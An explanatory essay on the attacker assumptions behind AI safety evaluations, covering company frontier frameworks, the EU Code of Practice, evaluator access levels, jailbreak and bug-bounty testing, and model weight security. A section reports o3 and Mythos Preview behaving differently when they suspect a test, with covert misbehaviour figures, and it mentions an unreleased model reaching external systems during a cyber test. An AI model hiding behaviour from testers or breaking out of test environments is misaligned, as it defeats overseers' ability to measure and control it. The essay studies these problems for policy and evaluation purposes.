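Evaluation results can also be too low, because testers may not draw out everything the model can do. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put far more effort into this than its own testers do, and concludes that its evaluations should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than it does.

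Overstating the risk leads a company to build safeguards it may not need. But if weak testing places a dangerous model below every level, the company can release it without assessing whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Assuming that all safeguards fail doesn't prevent this, because the error is in the estimate of what the model can do.

Under the changes OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards, and reviewers consider both before deployment. A journalist or official who quotes only the capabilities report will make a well-protected model sound as dangerous as an unprotected one.

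### Refusal tests of models that anyone can alter

A refusal test of an open-weight model assumes that the attacker uses the model exactly as published. The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 made this assumption for all eight models it tested, so its scores greatly understate what someone with a downloaded copy can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, refused almost every harmful request until the attacker took more control of how it generated answers.

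The figure "refuses 99.7 per cent of harmful requests" is mainly evidence about a model's default settings, but a regulator could read it as evidence about misuse. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators have particular reason to fine-tune a model if its users can do so. This applies to closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning as a service.

Company rules don't always specify what evidence an open release needs. A clause in Google DeepMind's rules lets the company accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks, but gives no test for deciding whether they do. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the new version of the framework better overall but still dependent on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

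### Safeguard tests and the bug bounty

Tests of safeguards come closest to measuring the first factor, but their results apply only to attackers with about the same skill, time and interface as the testers. For instance, the six hours that the UK's AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak GPT-5.5 is a measure of how long specialists took.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal to develop an internal method that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The company built an automated system and compared it with bug bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early.

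Anthropic set the goal of outperforming several hundred bounty hunters because it may need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests can simulate, eventually including state-sponsored teams. Meeting that goal would be progress, but it wouldn't show that the company can find the weaknesses such a team would find. Outside experts had already found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's two-stage classifier system that the bounty hunters missed.

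The table shows the attacker that each test assumes and the likely error when a reader applies the result to somebody else.

| Test | Attacker assumed | Recent example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability with safeguards off | Has already beaten every safeguard | Google DeepMind's comparison of models with its capability levels | Too high for ordinary users of a hosted model; too low if attackers draw out more than the testers did |
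| Refusals by an open-weight model | Uses the model as published | The MLCommons benchmark | Far too low for anyone who alters the model |
| Strength of safeguards | Has the testers' skill, time and interface | Anthropic's bug bounties; the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5 | Too low for more capable or more patient teams; too high for ordinary users if the testers had special access |

### Which attackers the companies count

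Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) calls for protection against stronger attackers as models become more capable. When a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show they can stop individuals and relatively small teams. When a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, the recommendation extends to teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, it extends to groups backed by the most powerful states.

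Anthropic considers attackers who steal the weights as well as those who use the product at each of these thresholds. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft at the first threshold, and expects developers to need roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels at the higher ones. At the last threshold, it also considers malicious employees, including the chief executive, because internal tools may have fewer restrictions than the public product.

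These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting all of them alone. For known weapons, it expects to keep meeting its recommendation. For new weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of request. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them. Anthropic does not promise, as part of this plan, to stop the well-resourced team described in the recommendation.

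The company also defines the minimum strength of its classifiers relative to its first Constitutional Classifiers, rather than by the attacker they should withstand. A reader can check whether the new classifiers are at least as good as the old ones without learning whether either would stop a team with a million dollars.

Google DeepMind defines misuse as threat actors using a deployed or stolen model's critical capabilities to cause harm, so its definition, too, includes both chat users and people who have the model's weights. The definition covers hacking and large-scale manipulation as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic's table has no separate threshold for hacking, although its threat reports describe many attackers using Claude to hack.

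The two companies also treat insiders differently. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, and relies on security measures to prevent staff and outsiders from taking or altering the weights. Its misuse safeguards would not cover an employee who misused an internal version without copying it, whereas Anthropic includes such an employee among possible misusers at its highest threshold.

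The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes attackers by expertise. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It can reach the "Critical" threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during a cyber test.

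All three frameworks concern harm on a very large scale, so they largely exclude an attack in which a stranger emails a company's assistant and steals a few files, however often it works. An agent rated low risk under one of these frameworks may still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

The companies also consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models have similar capabilities and few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both Anthropic's board and a separate oversight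 trust must approve its risk report.

These clauses make attackers who have model weights relevant to decisions about closed models. If a good open-weight model is already available, a company can argue that anyone its safeguards stop will download that model instead, so stronger safeguards would prevent little harm. The argument may be correct, but it depends on how capable the open model is after fine-tuning. OpenAI, for example, did not measure this when it compared gpt-oss with its rivals.

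Google DeepMind also considers how often related incidents have happened and how severe they were. This tends to produce a low estimate, because many attacks go unnoticed and a new capability has no history of misuse.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can sign and follow the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI notes there that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so the company's internal decisions and its legal documents may not address the same risk.

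Charnock and colleagues explain that signatories must test whether their safeguards work as planned and whether people can get round them, including under adversarial pressure. When signatories test capabilities, they must minimise the chance of missing an ability or being misled by a model that deliberately underperforms. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as misusers in the relevant scenario could. Signatories must also add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

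Signatories must state which threat actors their security protections are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is marginal-risk reasoning again, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model.

The Code calls for companies to prepare for a relevant attacker, plus a margin, and leaves much of the choice of attacker to them. Two signatories could follow it and still publish results that aren't comparable, if one prepared for a lone chemist and the other for a criminal group with a computing cluster.

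### How much access evaluators get

Under the Code, outside evaluators should receive "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. The Code doesn't specify what each of these involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill this gap, and they treat model access, information about the model, and time separately.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Match with the Code, as Charnock and colleagues read it |
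|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and replies, written reasoning, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | System prompt, topics left out of training, performance of safety filters | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also output probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, classifier responses | Detailed methods of the company's own tests | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, unrestricted choice of fine-tuning objective, full access to classifiers | Full internal reports, breakdown of training data, filter thresholds | More innovative |

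Charnock and colleagues call AL1 "black-box", although it includes a helpful-only model and the ability to turn off classifiers, which ordinary customers don't get. An evaluator with AL1 therefore has much more access than the chat user whom jailbreak researchers call a black-box attacker. Similarly, "grey-box" access lets an evaluator fine-tune the model, which studies of open-weight models usually class as a white-box attack. A regulator who sees "black-box" in a safety report needs to know whether it describes the tester's access or the expected attacker's.

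Time is at least as important as depth of access, since testers can make little use of extra information if they have no time to read it. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can look for obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

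The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, is less detailed. It says evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the property they are testing. Where relevant, they should also get the system prompt, information about training, the company's own test results and what it knows about the model's weaknesses. If users can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. This last rule links evaluators' access to that of attackers, and would prevent evaluators from judging such a model by its refusals.

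"Sufficient access" is vague enough that a company could decide queries are sufficient for almost anything. AL1 to AL3 are easier to check, but they are based on what companies have publicly said they provide, so a developer can't treat them as an official interpretation of the Code. Charnock and colleagues also warn that following best practice, or even matching the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

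Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a risk report with almost no redactions, can ask questions, and publish their views after about 30 days. The terms don't cover access to the model, so reviewers can find mistakes in the company's argument but not jailbreaks that the company missed. Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report on it is heavily redacted, or when its oversight trust requests one.

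### When the model is the adversary

Evaluators sometimes need access that no human attacker would have, because the model itself may hide the behaviour they are looking for. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues this for tests of deception and loss of control. It focuses on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

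Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, writes before acting. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages in other cases, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. A tester who could only send prompts and read replies would have recorded 13.2 per cent in the first set of cases, little more than half the rate without the test-aware reasoning.

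Reading a model's written reasoning can also miss evaluation awareness. Anthropic looked for signs of it in the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent where the model wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

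Apollo therefore wants evaluators to receive at least the model's raw written reasoning and intermediate activations, fine-tuning access, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company suppresses evaluation awareness during its own tests, it should give outside evaluators an equivalent tool. More generally, outside evaluators should have the same access as the company's own testers unless the company can show that they don't need it.

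Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers and would benefit from better access, but the experiment on o3 supports its case, because an evaluator can't edit a model's reasoning through an ordinary chat window. The results are less reliable as estimates of what o3 would do for a customer, since editing the reasoning might change more than the model's belief about whether it is being tested. Readings of internal activity can also be wrong.

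Apollo disagrees with Charnock and colleagues about how soon access to activations should become normal. Charnock and colleagues class it as "more innovative", partly because they found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model. Apollo wants official guidance to treat access to intermediate activations as part of the state of the art for loss-of-control tests. It notes that the Code already lists activations, gradients and output scores among what in-house evaluators should have where appropriate. Current practice is a poor reason to withhold access that a test needs, but it does mean that companies have yet to build much of the infrastructure to provide that access securely.

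### Leaks and staff time

Developers have reasons to be cautious about granting access. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. A leaked record of classifier weaknesses would help attackers, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Even when nothing leaks, the company's staff must set up accounts, supervise sessions and answer questions, often just before a release.

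Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) assess these dangers for closed models in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their report for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, draws on 39 experts and had Google's support. They rate how much each form of access would contribute to each security risk, and the table gives some of their ratings.

| Evaluator's access | Model theft | Jailbreaks | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
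|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies | Medium | High | Not rated | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |

Every form of access carries some risk, and permission to change a model's internals carries the most overall. Query access has a "high" risk rating for jailbreaks, but every customer already has it, so refusing evaluators deeper access does not remove that risk.

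The ratings are expert judgements about how access could contribute to harm, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative. The ratings don't measure how often evaluators leak secrets, and many of the incidents in the report had nothing to do with evaluations. The closest example to an evaluator leak is Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights became public after the company shared them with approved researchers. This leak is a good argument against sending out copies of the weights, but a weaker one against letting evaluators run approved experiments on the company's own computers.

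Many of the remedies are ordinary security practices. A company can let evaluators measure activations or fine-tune through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. It can also log their sessions, set their credentials to expire automatically and show the most sensitive documents only on its own premises. Charnock and colleagues think such measures already make AL2 practical. They are more cautious about hardware and cryptographic tools that would let outsiders study a model without seeing confidential details, because some are still slow or awkward to run on very large models.

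These measures add work without adding capacity. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a dedicated contact person and using standard terms, so that companies and evaluators don't have to renegotiate every test. That would save time on paperwork, but companies would still have to leave 20 days in the release schedule for an evaluation that takes that long.

### Labelling results from privileged testers

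Extra access helps evaluators with more than detecting deception. With output probabilities, they can estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs from fewer samples. With a helpful-only version, they can tell whether a model is refusing or doesn't know the answer. With classifier scores, they can find in days a weakness that might take an outsider months, which helps a company that has to fix it before release.

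Giving testers more access than an attacker would have helps them find problems, but it makes them less representative of the attacker. Suppose a specialist who can see classifier scores finds a jailbreak in four hours. Most readers would take "jailbroken in four hours" to mean that a customer could do the same. A fair report would include the fact that the specialist had the scores and faced no account bans, along with the result of trying the finished jailbreak text from an ordinary account.

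Access labels matter just as much when testers find nothing. If a team had one week and could only send queries, the report should include those limits next to the result, because "no critical weaknesses found" otherwise sounds like it covers all attackers. A company might also leave a favourable test unlabelled while listing every privilege the testers had in an unfavourable one. A standard set of access levels would make such selective labelling harder.

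### Worst-case and realistic assumptions

People who favour worst-case assumptions point out that attackers choose their moment and keep improving, while a test covers only a short period in the past. Model weights can leak, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Testers also tend to miss things, and a pessimistic assumption leaves some room for their mistakes. Rescorla goes further, arguing that preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical at all, since they can turn to open models that are already powerful enough for many purposes. On this view, policymakers should concentrate on limiting the harm that follows from misuse. For hacking, that might mean getting vulnerable software fixed faster.

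One objection is that a test which assumes every safeguard has failed gives a well-protected model and an unprotected one the same score, so it gives companies no reason to improve their protections and regulators no way to reward those that do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how developers test them. Rescorla grants that guardrails on hosted models are modestly effective. Assuming the worst also does harm if it keeps a useful model from doctors or from people who defend computer networks.

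People who prefer realistic assumptions want to estimate the harm that actual attackers are likely to do. Most people who misuse a chatbot have limited skill and patience. A company that prepares for an attack by a state intelligence agency may neglect the stolen passwords and careless permissions behind many real incidents. Grosse and colleagues' survey of practitioners supports the complaint that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they would in practice.

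Nobody has a good estimate of how many attackers are novices and how many are experts, and novices can copy a jailbreak as soon as an expert publishes it. Once that happens, the skill of the typical attacker matters much less than how soon the company blocks the jailbreak.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose an unprotected model would raise a novice's chance of completing some harmful project by *u* percentage points, and that a fraction *b* of novices can normally get past the safeguards. For a fraction *t* of the year, a public jailbreak lets all of them through. If novices start their projects evenly through the year and each project is short, the average increase is

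*u* × [*t* + (1 − *t*) × *b*].

With invented values of 4 points for *u*, 10 per cent for *b*, and three months of the year for *t*, the average is 1.3 points. A test with safeguards off would give 4 points, about three times the average. A test with safeguards on, run in a month with no public jailbreak, would give 0.4 points, about a third of the average. If only one public jailbreak appeared each year and the company blocked it within a week or so, the average would fall to about 0.5 points, close to the result with safeguards on.

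The dispute is therefore partly about how fast a company can respond, which a one-off test doesn't measure. A developer that hosts its model, monitors accounts and can show that it has fixed problems quickly has a fair claim to be judged against realistic attackers. That claim is weaker for harms so severe that even a few days of access before a fix would be too long. A developer that publishes weights can't make the claim, because once someone shares a method for removing the refusals, it works permanently on every existing copy.
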